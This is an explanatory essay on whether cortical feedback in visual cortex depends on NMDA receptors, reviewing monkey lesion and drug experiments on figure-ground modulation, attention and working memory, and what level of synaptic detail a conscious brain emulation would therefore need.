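# NMDA receptors, cortical feedback and the synaptic detail a conscious brain emulation would need

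## Feedforward and feedback signals in visual cortex, and the two receptors that carry them

Recurrent processing theory is a theory of consciousness that the Dutch neuroscientist Victor Lamme has developed since about 2000, mostly from experiments on vision. A visual stimulus first sets off the feedforward sweep, a wave of activity that travels from the eye up through a series of cortical areas. Higher areas then send feedback to lower ones, and neurons within each area signal to each other over horizontal connections. Lamme calls this exchange over feedback and horizontal connections recurrent processing. He holds that recurrent processing in sensory cortex is enough for conscious experience, and that the feedforward sweep alone is not, however far up it gets. On this view a person can consciously see something without attending to it, remembering it or being able to report it. Much of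 the case for the theory is that the sweep works well without awareness. Lamme notes in *The Crack of Dawn* (2015) that most visual neurons pick out their preferred features as well under anaesthesia as in waking, and that patients who have lost conscious sight in part of the visual field can still guess above chance whether a shape there is a square or a circle.

Experiments in monkeys suggest that feedback and the feedforward sweep depend on different receptor molecules at synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to the next. Feedback seems to depend on NMDA receptors, and the feedforward sweep on AMPA receptors. This matters for emulation, which means building a computer model that reproduces the working of a particular brain, or part of one, closely enough to behave as it does. If conscious sight depends on feedback, and feedback depends on a peculiarity of NMDA receptors,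 then a model that copies only which neurons connect to which, and how strongly, might leave out something that consciousness needs. But perhaps any connection running in the right direction would be enough.

### One stimulus on its way through the cortex

Most of the evidence on feedforward and feedback signals in visual cortex comes from macaque monkeys. When a picture appears in front of a macaque, signals pass from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to V1, the primary visual cortex, where neurons start to fire after about 40 ms. Each V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the image, its receptive field, typically about one degree of visual angle across (roughly a little finger's width at arm's length). Most respond best to a line at one particular orientation. V1 sends signals to the neighbouring area, V2, and to areas further up, including MT, whose neurons respond best to motion,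 and V4 and inferior temporal cortex, whose neurons respond best to shapes and objects. Receptive fields get larger along the way because each neuron pools the output of many neurons below it.

Lamme and Roelfsema (2000), in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, compared the response latencies of different areas and concluded that activity reaches many of them very soon after an image appears. Bullier (2001), in *Integrated model of visual processing*, made the same kind of comparison and found that neurons in MT, and even in an eye-movement area of the frontal lobe, respond at almost the same time as neurons in V1 and V2. Higher areas can therefore send feedback to V1 early in its response.

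Nearly every area that receives signals from V1 also sends signals back. In the macaque, feedforward input from the thalamus enters V1 mainly in a middle layer, 4C, whereas feedback and horizontal connections avoid that layer and end in the layers above and below it (Zhu and colleagues, *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow*). Because of this separation, experimenters can use an electrode that spans the layers to pick up differences between the two kinds of input.

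Feedback connections are faster than horizontal connections and reach further. According to Bullier, horizontal axons in V1 conduct at a median of about 0.33 metres per second and feedback axons about ten times faster, so a signal from V2 needs only 1 or 2 ms to reach V1. Near the centre of gaze, where V1 devotes a lot of cortex to each degree of the image, a signal takes about 60 ms to travel the length of a horizontal axon, which covers only about 0.6 degrees of the visual field. A review, *Reaching beyond the classical receptive field of V1 neurons*, concludes that horizontal connections are too slow and too short to explain all the effects that distant parts of an image have on a V1 neuron, and that feedback is the more likely source of the long-range effects.

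### Lamme's textured square

Much of the later work builds on a 1995 experiment in which Lamme showed awake monkeys a screen full of short line segments. The segments all had the same orientation except within a square region, where they were perpendicular to the rest. People see a textured square on a textured background, although the two are equally bright. Lamme recorded from V1 neurons and moved the square so that a neuron's receptive field was sometimes inside it and sometimes on the background. He arranged the orientations so that the receptive field contained exactly the same lines in both cases.

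For about 100 ms, the neuron responded identically to both pictures. It then fired more when its patch belonged to the square. This extra, delayed firing is called figure-ground modulation. The lines inside the receptive field were the same in both pictures, so what surrounded them must have caused the extra firing, and that information must have reached the neuron from elsewhere in the brain.

Zipser, Lamme and Schiller (1996), in *Contextual modulation in primary visual cortex*, got the effect with figures that differed from the background in depth, colour or brightness as well as in orientation, and measured it across figures 8 to 10 degrees wide, far larger than one receptive field. To test whether the initial burst of firing caused the delay, they showed a uniform texture, waited for the burst to settle, and then changed only the region outside the receptive field so that a figure appeared.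 The neuron's firing rose again 80 to 100 ms later, so the delay does not come from the burst. When they used depth cues to turn the same patch of texture from a floating square into a background seen through a frame, the modulation followed what an observer would perceive.

*Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* summarizes the response of V1 neurons in three stages. The neurons signal the orientation of lines at about 40 ms, respond more strongly along the edges of the square about 40 ms later, and respond more strongly across its whole surface about 40 ms after that.

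### Why the modulation serves as a marker of feedback

Lamme, Hans Supèr and their colleagues tested where the signal comes from by removing much of the cortex above V1 and V2, including parts of V3, V4, MT and several areas beyond. The V1 neurons still responded to lines, kept their orientation preferences and fired more at the edges of the square, but they no longer fired more at its centre. Horizontal connections within V1, perhaps with help from V2, would explain the extra firing at the edges, since neighbouring orientations can be compared locally. The extra firing at the centre evidently depends on the higher areas.

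Two later experiments support the same conclusion without destroying tissue. In *Distinct Feedforward and Feedback Effects of Microstimulation in Visual Cortex*, Klink, Dagnino and colleagues (2017) passed small currents into V4 of monkeys. When the stimulation suppressed V4 activity, the difference between V1's responses to figure and background shrank. In *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice*, Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) used light to silence V1 only after its initial response, and found that the mice needed V1's later activity to tell figure from background.

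A study of monkeys that missed the figure links the modulation to seeing. Supèr and colleagues (2001), in *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex*, trained monkeys to move their eyes to a textured square when one appeared and to keep still on the 20% of trials without one. On about 8% of the trials with a square, the animals kept still anyway. The first 100 ms of V1 activity was the same on those trials as on the rest, but figure-ground modulation was absent. In masking experiments, when a second pattern followed the square within about 50 ms, monkeys could not locate the square and the modulation was also absent, although V1 neurons still distinguished the orientations of the lines.

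This is good evidence that the late signal is correlated with perception, but weaker evidence that it causes perception. Supèr's group later found that on trials where the monkey detected the figure, V1 neurons were more active and fired more synchronously in the 100 ms before it appeared. A poor cortical state before the figure appeared could therefore cause both the missing modulation and the failure to detect the figure.

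Arall, Romeo and Supèr (2012) point out in *Role of Feedforward and Feedback Projections in Figure-Ground Responses* that the monkeys with lesions could still detect textured figures in the affected part of the visual field, although their figure-ground perception suffered in other respects. They suggest that some segregation of figure from ground happens without feedback from the missing areas and without awareness. This is compatible with recurrent processing theory, since blindsight patients also detect things they do not consciously see. But if detection can survive without that feedback, then detection alone, the usual substitute for a monkey's report, is a poor guide to whether the feedback signal is present.

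### Switching off V2 and MT

Experiments that temporarily inactivate a single area have given mixed results. Hupé, James and colleagues (2001), in *Response modulations by static texture surround in area V1*, injected the inhibitory transmitter GABA into V2 of three anaesthetised macaques, silencing a strip 2 to 4 mm wide, while they recorded from 70 neurons in V1. Bars placed around a neuron's receptive field changed its response to a central bar just as they had before the injection. This was true even of effects that began about 40 ms after the response itself, a delay that feedback might have explained. But about a tenth of the neurons responded less to the central bar when it was shown alone.

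Cooling MT had much larger effects. Bullier describes experiments in which a faint bar moved across a textured background. When the background moved with the bar, the responses of neurons in V1, V2 and V3 normally fell, by an average of 68% for the faintest bars. With MT cooled, they fell by only 17%. MT's influence appeared within the first 10 ms of the response.

Late activity is therefore not the same as feedback. Some feedback acts almost at once, and some delayed effects survive the loss of the main area that feeds back to V1. Slow axons cannot explain why figure-ground modulation takes 100 ms to appear, because a feedback signal crosses between neighbouring areas in a millisecond or two. The higher areas may need that time to locate the figure, or the signal may also depend on slow horizontal connections. The V2 experiment used rings of bars in anaesthetised animals. Figure-ground modulation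 of the kind Lamme described vanishes under anaesthesia, so the experiment could not have shown whether that modulation needs V2.

Some researchers doubt that feedback creates the modulation. Arall and colleagues describe a computer model of spiking neurons, without feedback, that separates figure from ground by inhibition from the surround. A neuron on a large uniform background gets a lot of inhibition from neighbours that respond to the same texture, while a neuron on a small figure gets less. In their account, feedback only boosts a difference that the feedforward sweep has already made. They also cite Rossi and colleagues, who in 2001 reported little sign of figure-ground modulation in macaque cortex, though a reply that Supèr co-wrote argued that Rossi's group had underestimated it.

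The inhibition model depends on the figure being smaller than the background, as it was in nearly all the older experiments. In *Gestalt laws enhance the representation of figures over backgrounds*, van Ham, Jeurissen and colleagues (2026) made the two regions equally wide and used other cues, such as closed outlines and convex shape, to make one look like the figure. Their monkeys compared the contrast of two small patches, a task for which the figure did not matter. V1 still responded more strongly to figure regions, so relative size cannot be the whole explanation. However, the effect was small. Even with all the cues combined, only 26% of 111 recording sites showed a significant difference, and the modulation was stronger in V4 than in V1. Attention to the figure probably explains part of the larger effects in earlier work.

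Figure-ground modulation is still the best marker of feedback in V1, but only in the case supported by lesion evidence, which is extra firing at the centre of a textured figure, late in the response, in an awake animal.

### AMPA and NMDA receptors

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex use the transmitter glutamate. When a spike arrives, the sending neuron releases glutamate into the narrow gap between the cells, where it binds to receptors on the receiving neuron. AMPA and NMDA receptors are both channels that open when glutamate binds and let positively charged ions through. Each is named after an artificial compound that activates it but not the other. A resting neuron sits at about −70 mV relative to the fluid outside, and the inflow of positive charge depolarises it, making its voltage less negative. If the voltage rises far enough, the neuron fires its own spike.

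AMPA receptors open within a fraction of a millisecond and their current ends within a few milliseconds, so spikes that arrive 20 ms apart produce separate responses. NMDA currents rise more slowly and last for tens to hundreds of milliseconds, so the responses to successive inputs add together. Free glutamate disappears from the synaptic gap long before the NMDA current ends. Behe, Colquhoun and Wyllie (1999) explain that the current's duration depends mostly on how slowly the channels close after the glutamate is gone.

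How slowly an NMDA receptor's current decays depends on the receptor's subunits. Each receptor has four, typically two NR1 and two NR2. NR2 comes in several variants, and the most common in cortex are NR2A and NR2B (called GluN2A and GluN2B in newer papers). In cultured cells engineered to produce specific receptors, the current decays over roughly 50 ms with NR2A and roughly 300 ms with NR2B. The exact figures vary with temperature and method, but NR2B is consistently slower. Young brains contain mostly NR2B, and the share of NR2A grows with age. Some drugs block NR2B receptors and largely spare NR2A, so experimenters can test which variant matters.

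NMDA receptors are interesting for feedback because of their magnesium block. Magnesium ions outside the cell are positively charged, and the negative interior of a resting neuron pulls them into the open channel, where they stick. Almost no current can then pass, even when glutamate has bound and opened the channel. Depolarisation weakens the pull, so the magnesium leaves and current flows. An NMDA receptor therefore passes substantial current only when the sending neuron releases glutamate and other inputs have already partly depolarised the receiving neuron.

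Modellers nearly always describe the block with a formula that Craig Jahr and Charles Stevens published in 1990, after recording from rat hippocampal neurons. It gives the fraction of open channels that magnesium is not plugging at voltage V (in millivolts), where [Mg] is the magnesium concentration outside the cell in millimoles per litre (mM):

B(V) = 1 / (1 + [Mg]/3.57 · exp(−0.062 V))

The constant 3.57 is the magnesium concentration, in mM, that would block half the channels at 0 mV. The constant 0.062 sets how steeply the block depends on voltage: each 16 mV of depolarisation shrinks the exponential term by a factor of about 2.7. At −70 mV the exponential is exp(4.34), or about 77. With magnesium at 1 mM, close to its level in the brain, dividing by 3.57 gives 21.5, so the unblocked fraction is 1/(1 + 21.5), or about 4%. It rises to 23% at −40 mV and 51% at −20 mV.

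The current through a synapse also depends on the driving force, the distance between the neuron's voltage and the voltage at which inflow and outflow balance, which for both receptors is near 0 mV. Depolarisation reduces the driving force. For an AMPA receptor that is the whole story, and a given number of open channels passes less current the more depolarised the neuron is. For an NMDA receptor the relief of the block more than makes up for it, at least over this range. Multiplying the unblocked fraction by the driving force, with the same number of open channels throughout, gives:

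| Voltage of receiving neuron | NMDA channels unblocked | NMDA current (arbitrary units) | AMPA current (same units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −70 mV | 4% | 3.1 | 70 |
| −40 mV | 23% | 9.2 | 40 |
| −20 mV | 51% | 10.2 | 20 |

As the membrane potential rises from −70 to −40 mV, the NMDA current triples and the AMPA current falls by more than 40%. Real synapses hold different numbers of the two receptors, so only the trend within each column is meaningful. NMDA current amplifies the activity of a neuron that other input is already driving, but has little effect on a silent one.

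Figure-ground modulation looks like that kind of amplification, because it adds firing to V1 neurons that already have lines in their receptive fields. When Klink and colleagues stimulated V4, they saw no excitation in V1, only reductions in firing. In the experiments that Bullier describes, cooling MT did not change the spontaneous firing of neurons in lower areas, but it reduced their responses as soon as a stimulus entered the receptive field. Bullier inferred that feedback acts non-linearly on activity that other connections have produced. The NMDA receptor would be well suited to this, and drugs that block it in V1 of awake monkeys do weaken figure-ground modulation. But the similarity between the receptor's behaviour and that of feedback does not by itself identify the mechanism. Bullier suggested that feedback adjusts the gain of lower neurons, which a circuit could do in several ways.

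Most excitatory synapses in cortex, including feedforward ones, contain both AMPA and NMDA receptors, so neither receptor is exclusive to feedforward or feedback signals. *Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse* states the usual claim carefully, saying that excitation in the first phase relies *mainly* on AMPA receptors. The hypothesis is about how much each phase depends on each receptor.

### Four degrees of synaptic detail

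An emulation has to represent synapses, but its builders can choose how much of a synapse's function to include. It helps to distinguish four levels of detail.

1. Generic connections. Each synapse has a sign (excitatory or inhibitory), a strength and perhaps a delay. The receiving neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by its strength. Feedback can exist in such a model, since a connection may run from a higher area to a lower one, but a feedback synapse works in the same way as any other.

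2. Receptor kinetics. The model also keeps how quickly each receptor's current rises and decays, and how it depends on voltage. The current through an NMDA synapse becomes g · s(t) · B(V) · (V − E), where g is the maximum conductance, s(t) the fraction of channels that glutamate has opened at time t, and E the balance voltage near 0 mV. An AMPA synapse has the same equation without B(V), and a much briefer s(t).

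3. Plasticity rules. The model keeps the rules by which activity strengthens or weakens synapses in a lasting way. NMDA receptors come in here a second time, because they admit calcium, and calcium inside the receiving neuron sets off many of these changes.

4. The molecules themselves. The model follows the receptor proteins, their subunits, the calcium and the enzymes that act on them, so that decay times and learning rules come out of the simulation and nobody has to put them in by hand.

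The degrees of detail are not strictly cumulative. Many models combine generic connections with a plasticity rule but have no receptors, and a model with detailed kinetics can hold every synaptic strength fixed. Models can also differ within a degree. The simplest choice for s(t) is to add a curve of fixed shape each time a spike arrives. Destexhe and Sejnowski (1994) argue instead for kinetic schemes, in which channels move between states such as closed and open at rates that depend on the transmitter. The simplest such scheme is ds/dt = αT(1 − s) − βs, where T is the concentration of glutamate in the gap and α and β are the rates of opening and closing. Once the glutamate has gone, s decays with a time constant of 1/β, so 5 ms gives something like an AMPA current and 100 ms something like an NMDA current. Even the Jahr and Stevens formula is a simplification, because in it magnesium leaves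 the channel instantly. In real receptors, part of the unblocking lags behind the voltage, to an extent that depends on the NR2 subunit.

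## Blocking receptors in the cortex of awake monkeys

If feedback in V1 depends on NMDA receptors, a drug that blocks those receptors should weaken it. Experimenters test this by lowering a fine pipette into a monkey's cortex, next to the recording electrode, and releasing a tiny amount of an antagonist, a drug that blocks a particular receptor. The drug reaches very little of the brain, so the monkey stays awake and keeps doing its task. Most of these experiments use one of three antagonists. CNQX blocks AMPA receptors and the similar kainate receptors. APV blocks NMDA receptors in general, and ifenprodil blocks those that contain the NR2B subunit.

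### Three drugs and figure-ground modulation

Self, Roelfsema and colleagues, including Lamme and Supèr, used all three drugs in *Different glutamate receptors convey feedforward and recurrent processing in macaque V1* (2012). They used the response to the visual stimulus itself as their measure of feedforward input, and figure-ground modulation as their measure of recurrent processing. Their electrode had a row of contacts running from layer 1 of V1 to layer 6, so they could record at every depth at once. They injected the drug by pressure at a single point, the border between layers 4 and 5.

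CNQX strongly reduced the visual response but had no effect on figure-ground modulation. Both NMDA antagonists, APV and ifenprodil, reduced figure-ground modulation. APV also slightly lowered the visual response, while ifenprodil raised it.

A drug that simply made V1 neurons less excitable should have weakened both signals, and neither CNQX nor ifenprodil did that. A difference in dose strength between CNQX and APV doesn't explain the pattern either. If the CNQX dose had just been stronger, CNQX should have weakened both signals more than APV did, but each drug had the larger effect on a different signal.

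The most striking of the three results came from ifenprodil, which made V1 neurons respond more strongly to the stimulus but reduced the difference in their firing between figure and background. A lack of visual drive therefore does not explain the weaker modulation.

This is good evidence that NMDA receptors contribute more to figure-ground modulation than to the first response. But APV also lowered the visual response a little, so some NMDA current probably contributes to that response too. The result is not evidence that AMPA receptors carry only feedforward signals and NMDA receptors only feedback.

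The magnesium block also makes a strict division unlikely. In V1, the depolarisation that relieves the block comes largely from feedforward input through AMPA receptors. If CNQX removes much of that input, magnesium should block more of the NMDA channels again, including any at feedback synapses. So one would expect CNQX to weaken figure-ground modulation even if feedback arrived entirely through NMDA receptors, but the modulation did not weaken.

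Several explanations are possible. CNQX may have left enough drive to keep the NMDA channels open, or feedback may arrive on parts of the neuron that it can depolarise by itself. The result may also depend on whether modulation is expressed as a difference in spikes or as a percentage. Suppose a neuron fires 50 spikes per second when its patch belongs to the background and 60 when it belongs to a figure, and a drug halves both rates. The difference drops from 10 spikes per second to 5, but the figure still evokes 20% more firing than the background. A drug that scaled down everything the neuron did would therefore preserve the percentage but not the difference. If the difference itself survived, that would be surprising and would favour a separate route for feedback.

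The experiment also does not show whether the monkeys' perception changed. Self and colleagues suggested that their result might offer a way to disrupt recurrent processing selectively and so test its role in perception. An NR2B antagonist looks like a good tool for this, since it weakened the modulation without weakening the visual response.

### Attention in the same area

Feedback is thought to underlie the effects of attention in V1 as well as figure-ground modulation. When a monkey attends to a place without looking at it, V1 neurons with receptive fields there fire somewhat more. The signal to attend comes from higher areas, so most researchers assume that feedback causes the extra firing. If feedback in general relies on NMDA receptors, APV should reduce this extra firing too.

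Herrero, Gieselmann and colleagues (2013), working in Alexander Thiele's laboratory in Newcastle, tested this in two monkeys in *Attention-Induced Variance and Noise Correlation Reduction in Macaque V1*. While the monkey kept its eyes on a central point, a brief cue directed its attention either to the recorded neuron's receptive field or elsewhere. A bar then appeared in the receptive field, at the neuron's preferred orientation, and the monkey had to report a slight change of contrast at the attended place while ignoring changes at the other. The team released drugs by iontophoresis, using a weak electric current to drive charged drug molecules out of a pipette whose openings were only 20 to 40 micrometres from the electrode tip. They recorded from 451 neurons and kept the 221 that were stable enough. They applied APV to 82 of these, CNQX to 96, and NMDA itself, which activates the receptor,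 to the remaining 43.

Attention increased firing, as expected. Both antagonists lowered firing overall, CNQX slightly more than APV, though the difference between them was just short of statistical significance. Neither drug changed the effect of attention on the firing rate. The index of this effect, the difference between the attended and unattended rates divided by their sum, did not differ significantly with and without APV.

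That index is a proportion, so a drug that scales both rates equally doesn't change it. With rates of 60 and 50 spikes per second, the index is 10/110, or 0.09. If APV cuts both by a fifth, they become 48 and 40, and the difference shrinks from 10 spikes to 8, but the index is still 0.09. The result does rule out that APV reduced the attentional part of the response by a larger proportion than the rest, as it should have if attention's extra firing came through NMDA receptors and the rest of the response mostly through AMPA receptors.

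APV did interfere with other effects of attention. A neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial, and attention normally makes it more consistent. Herrero and colleagues measured this variability by dividing the variance of the response by its mean. Attention lowered the ratio without a drug but not under APV. It also didn't lower the ratio significantly under CNQX, but the test for an interaction between drug and attention just missed the threshold (p = 0.052). Unlike APV, CNQX also made responses more variable wherever the monkey was attending.

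The two drugs differed more clearly in their effect on noise correlations. Neighbouring neurons often fire more than usual, or less than usual, on the same trials. Averaging over many neurons does not remove these shared fluctuations, so they make V1's output less reliable for the areas that receive it. Attention normally reduces noise correlations. APV abolished this effect, leaving the correlations at about the level seen when the monkey attended elsewhere. CNQX raised noise correlations in both attention conditions, but attention still reduced them.

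The drugs also had a small effect on the monkeys' behaviour, which surprised the team because so little tissue was exposed to them. APV slowed the monkeys' reactions when they attended to the receptive field of the recorded neurons, but not when they attended elsewhere. CNQX slowed their reactions when they attended elsewhere and made them very slightly faster when they attended to the receptive field. This pattern is hard to interpret, but a general loss of excitability would not explain why two drugs that both lower firing had nearly opposite effects.

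So NMDA receptors in V1 are involved in attention. They affect how reliable the signal is, but not the relative size of the increase in firing. That increase seems to depend on a different transmitter, acetylcholine, as earlier work from the same laboratory found.

Herrero and colleagues had expected APV to reduce attention's effect on firing rates, because it reduces figure-ground modulation, and they offer two explanations for the mismatch. The first is that the drug was delivered differently. The figure-ground experiment used a pressure injection at the border of layers 4 and 5, which acts most strongly in those two layers. The upper layers receive much of their input from below, so their loss of modulation could be an indirect effect. The attention experiment used iontophoresis next to the electrode, which acts more directly on the recorded neuron. The second explanation is that figure-ground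 and attention signals reach V1 through different kinds of connection, and only the figure-ground connections rely on NMDA receptors to raise firing rates. Neither experiment manipulated both attention and figures, so the comparison is between results from different laboratories, tasks and methods of drug delivery.

If the first explanation is right, the earlier result shows that a patch of V1 needs its NMDA receptors to produce figure-ground modulation, but not that the recorded neurons receive feedback through them. If the second is right, only some feedback depends on NMDA receptors. Recurrent processing theory could still be true in that case, since Lamme separates consciousness from attention, but one could not infer which receptors a signal acts through from whether it is feedforward or feedback.

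In a later experiment from the Newcastle laboratory, *Contribution of Ionotropic Glutamatergic Receptors to Excitability and Attentional Signals*, Dasilva, Brandt and colleagues (2021) blocked the same receptors in the frontal eye field, one of the areas that direct attention. Neurons there needed both AMPA and NMDA receptors for normal excitability, but their attention signals persisted when either type was blocked. The researchers favour the explanation that each neuron belongs to a large network that the drug does not reach, and that this network makes up for the local loss. A signal that survives a local block may therefore still depend on the blocked receptor elsewhere.

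### Memory activity in prefrontal cortex

Some recurrent activity continues without a stimulus. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the frontal lobe, certain neurons keep firing for seconds after a spot of light disappears, while a monkey remembers where it was. The standard explanation is that neurons with the same preferred location keep exciting one another. Theorists had predicted that this would need NMDA receptors, because AMPA currents are so short that the activity would tend to become unstable and die out. If recurrent signals generally use NMDA receptors, that should be easiest to see here.

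*NMDA Receptors Subserve Persistent Neuronal Firing during Working Memory* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2013) suggests that memory neurons depend on NMDA receptors to keep firing. Monkeys saw a spot for half a second, waited two and a half seconds, and then moved their eyes to where the spot had been. The team used iontophoresis to apply MK801, which blocks NMDA receptors in general, and Ro25-6981, which blocks those containing NR2B. MK801 reduced firing in 14 out of 15 memory neurons, and Ro25-6981 reduced it in 26 out of 31. At higher doses, some neurons almost stopped firing during the task. Firing fell most when the monkey was remembering the neuron's preferred location, so the remaining signal carried less information about where the spot had been. When the monkey was resting, MK801 had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on spontaneous firing.

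AMPA antagonists had weaker and more mixed effects. They reduced the firing of 10 of 16 memory neurons and increased that of 3. Wang and colleagues concluded that the memory activity depends on NMDA receptors, and that AMPA receptors supply the background depolarisation that lets NMDA receptors work.

Roelfsema's laboratory, which had produced the figure-ground result, then ran a similar experiment and reached a different conclusion. Van Vugt, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Contribution of AMPA and NMDA Receptors to Persistent Firing* that the NMDA blockers in the 2013 experiment had stronger effects than the AMPA blockers in every phase of the task, including the cue phase, when the spot was on the screen. The NMDA blockers may have been more effective at the doses used. If NMDA receptors had a selective role in memory, NMDA blockers would do more harm, relative to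 AMPA blockers, during the delay than during the cue.

They looked for that pattern in three monkeys, with a shorter cue of 150 ms and a delay of one second. They kept the doses of APV and CNQX low, listening to the neuron's spikes over a loudspeaker and adjusting the current so that the drug disturbed the firing without silencing it. AMPA and NMDA receptors made comparable contributions to firing during both the cue and the delay, contrary to the hypothesis that AMPA receptors activate the neurons while the spot is visible and NMDA receptors then keep them firing.

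The drugs did differ in which remembered locations they affected. APV mostly lowered firing for the neuron's preferred location, with comparatively little effect when the monkey was remembering the opposite one, whereas CNQX lowered firing for both. Blocking NMDA receptors therefore removed more information about the remembered location, as in the earlier experiment. Van Vugt and colleagues attribute this to the magnesium block, which makes NMDA receptors multiply the activity of neurons that are already firing strongly, while AMPA receptors add roughly the same amount whatever the neuron is doing.

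The results of the two experiments differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both, NMDA antagonists reduced firing in all phases of the task, including the response to the visible spot, and mainly for the preferred location. Ro25-6981 also reduced firing in all four neurons Wang and colleagues tested that respond only briefly, to the spot itself. The main disagreement is about how much AMPA receptors matter. The 2020 experiment is better designed to answer that question, because it compares the phases of the task at doses where a difference could show. But it was done in a slightly different part of prefrontal cortex, in and around the frontal eye field, and used a shorter delay, so it does not rule out that some memory neurons depend heavily on NMDA receptors.

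A computer simulation in the 2013 paper gives another reason to doubt that NMDA receptors supplied nearly all of the excitation in neurons that fell almost silent under NMDA blockers. The model contained groups of 240 neurons that sustained each other's firing through NMDA receptors. When the team weakened the NMDA currents by 30% in just ten of those neurons, the ten almost stopped firing, while the average for the whole group fell only from 42 to 34 spikes per second. The simulation was meant to explain why a local drug can silence a neuron without affecting the monkey's memory, but it also implies that a modest loss of current can greatly reduce a neuron's firing.

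Differences between prefrontal cortex and V1 make it harder to maintain a simple rule that recurrent activity depends on NMDA receptors. Blocking NR2B receptors raised the response to a visual stimulus in V1 but lowered nearly all the activity measured in prefrontal cortex. AMPA antagonists didn't affect figure-ground modulation in V1 but weakened memory activity in prefrontal cortex, even though both are supposed to be recurrent. Lamme's theory is about sensory cortex, so it doesn't require prefrontal neurons to follow the same pattern. Still, anyone who infers a role for NMDA receptors from recurrent activity now has to make the case separately for each area.

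### What a drug beside the electrode can single out

An NMDA antagonist in the fluid around a neuron reaches all the NMDA receptors nearby, including those at feedback synapses, horizontal synapses and synapses from the layer below, and those on inhibitory neurons. None of these experiments could restrict the drug to feedback synapses. The finding that NMDA antagonists weaken figure-ground modulation could mean that feedback arrives through NMDA receptors, but it has other possible explanations.

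One possible explanation is that NMDA receptors amplify whatever the neuron is doing. Suppose feedforward and feedback synapses contain the same mixture of AMPA and NMDA receptors. A figure adds some feedback, so the neuron is a little more depolarised than it would be in response to the background. This frees more NMDA channels from magnesium at all its synapses, which enlarges the difference between figure and background. APV removes that enlargement, so the modulation shrinks even though the feedback synapses have the same receptors as the feedforward ones.

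A toy calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Let x be the total excitatory input to a neuron, set to 1 for the background and 1.2 for a figure, where the extra 0.2 is feedback. AMPA receptors contribute firing in proportion to x. NMDA receptors need both glutamate and depolarisation, and both grow with x, so their contribution grows roughly with x². If AMPA receptors supply 80 of the 100 spikes per second that the background evokes, and NMDA receptors the other 20, then:

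firing rate = 80x + 20x²

Blocking the NMDA receptors removes the second term. Halving the AMPA current halves the first term, and also roughly halves the second if most of the depolarisation comes from AMPA receptors.

| | Background | Figure | Difference | Difference relative to background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 100 | 124.8 | 24.8 | 25% |
| NMDA receptors blocked | 80 | 96 | 16 | 20% |
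| AMPA current halved | 50 | 62.4 | 12.4 | 25% |

With NMDA receptors blocked, the model's visual response falls by 20% and its modulation by 35%, even though it has no special feedback synapses. APV had a similar effect in V1, reducing the visual response slightly and the modulation more. The AMPA row resembles the CNQX result if modulation is expressed as a percentage, which doesn't change. If modulation is expressed in spikes, the model is wrong, because it predicts that the difference between figure and background should halve. Self and colleagues define figure-ground modulation as the increased activity of neurons representing figures compared with background, which sounds more like a difference in spikes. On that reading, the CNQX result is better evidence for a separate route than the APV result, which people usually cite.

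Van Vugt and colleagues cite earlier experiments in visual cortex that independently support the amplification in this account. In those experiments, NMDA receptors had large effects on neurons that a stimulus was driving well and smaller effects on weakly driven ones. Their own prefrontal recordings followed the same pattern. In both cases, the amplified difference could come from something other than feedback. NMDA receptors should also amplify the response of a neuron that fires more because a line has its preferred orientation.

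Older work in cats is also evidence against the idea that NMDA receptors serve only feedback. Kenneth Miller, Barbara Chapman and Michael Stryker (1989), in *Visual responses in adult cat visual cortex depend on N-methyl-D-aspartate receptors*, infused APV into the visual cortex of adult cats and found that it substantially reduced ordinary responses to visual stimuli. They tested this because other researchers were using APV to find out whether NMDA receptors are needed for experience to rewire the visual cortex. If the drug also weakens the neurons' responses, a failure to rewire may just reflect weaker activity. The cats were anaesthetised, and figure-ground modulation of the kind Lamme studied disappears in anaesthetised monkeys, so the responses that APV reduced were probably not the late feedback signal. APV had only a slight effect on the visual response in macaque V1, perhaps because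 a small injection reaches less tissue than the infusion did, or because cats differ from macaques. But NMDA receptors clearly contribute to feedforward responses in some mammals.

A second alternative explanation is timing. Just after a stimulus appears, the neuron is still near its resting voltage, so AMPA receptors must carry most of the current. As firing continues, the neuron stays depolarised and the slower NMDA currents add up. The share of NMDA current would then grow with time at every synapse, including feedforward ones, so an antagonist would disrupt late activity the most.

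In the attention experiment, Herrero and colleagues measured firing between 200 and 500 ms after the bar appeared, long after the feedforward sweep. APV lowered this firing almost as much as CNQX did, so NMDA receptors may contribute heavily to all late activity in V1, in which case we would expect them to contribute to figure-ground modulation too. This inference is only tentative because doses differ between laboratories.

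Neither amplification nor timing explains why ifenprodil raised the visual response, since both predict that an NMDA antagonist will lower it or leave it unchanged. Reduced inhibition is the obvious candidate. Inhibitory neurons have NMDA receptors too, and if ifenprodil weakened the excitation that reaches them, the neurons they normally restrain would fire more. This could also reduce the modulation. If inhibition from the surround creates the modulation, as in the feedback-free model that Arall and colleagues describe, then weakening that inhibition would raise the background response more than the figure response. The visual response would rise and the modulation would fall, as they did under ifenprodil, with no change at any feedback synapse. No one has shown that this is what happened, and the lesion and V4 stimulation experiments are strong reasons to think that feedback contributes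 to the modulation in intact animals. But feedback from V4 could itself act partly through inhibitory neurons in V1, so we cannot tell from the ifenprodil result which cells carry the relevant receptors.

If feedback has its own NMDA-rich synapses, all three drug effects on the modulation follow fairly naturally, though it is unclear how those synapses escape the magnesium block when CNQX removes the drive. The rise in the visual response under ifenprodil needs an extra assumption on any account. The separate-synapse reading fits the attention result poorly, unless attention uses different connections. The amplification reading fits that result better, because a drug that scales attended and unattended firing alike leaves the index unchanged. Even the toy model above, which amplifies more steeply than that, predicts only a small fall in the index, from 0.11 to 0.09. The amplification reading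 also fits the prefrontal recordings and the cat results, but it fits the CNQX result poorly if the modulation survived in spikes, and it cannot explain the ifenprodil result without also invoking inhibition.

The drug experiments make it likely that NMDA receptors in V1 are important for figure-ground modulation, but leave it uncertain whether the receptors that matter are at feedback synapses. If feedback has its own NMDA-rich synapses, the builders of an emulation would need to identify those synapses, or at least treat feedback and feedforward connections differently. If NMDA receptors amplify any strong input, it would be enough to give every excitatory synapse on the neuron the same mix of receptors, or perhaps to leave the receptors out and give the neuron a steeper response to its input.

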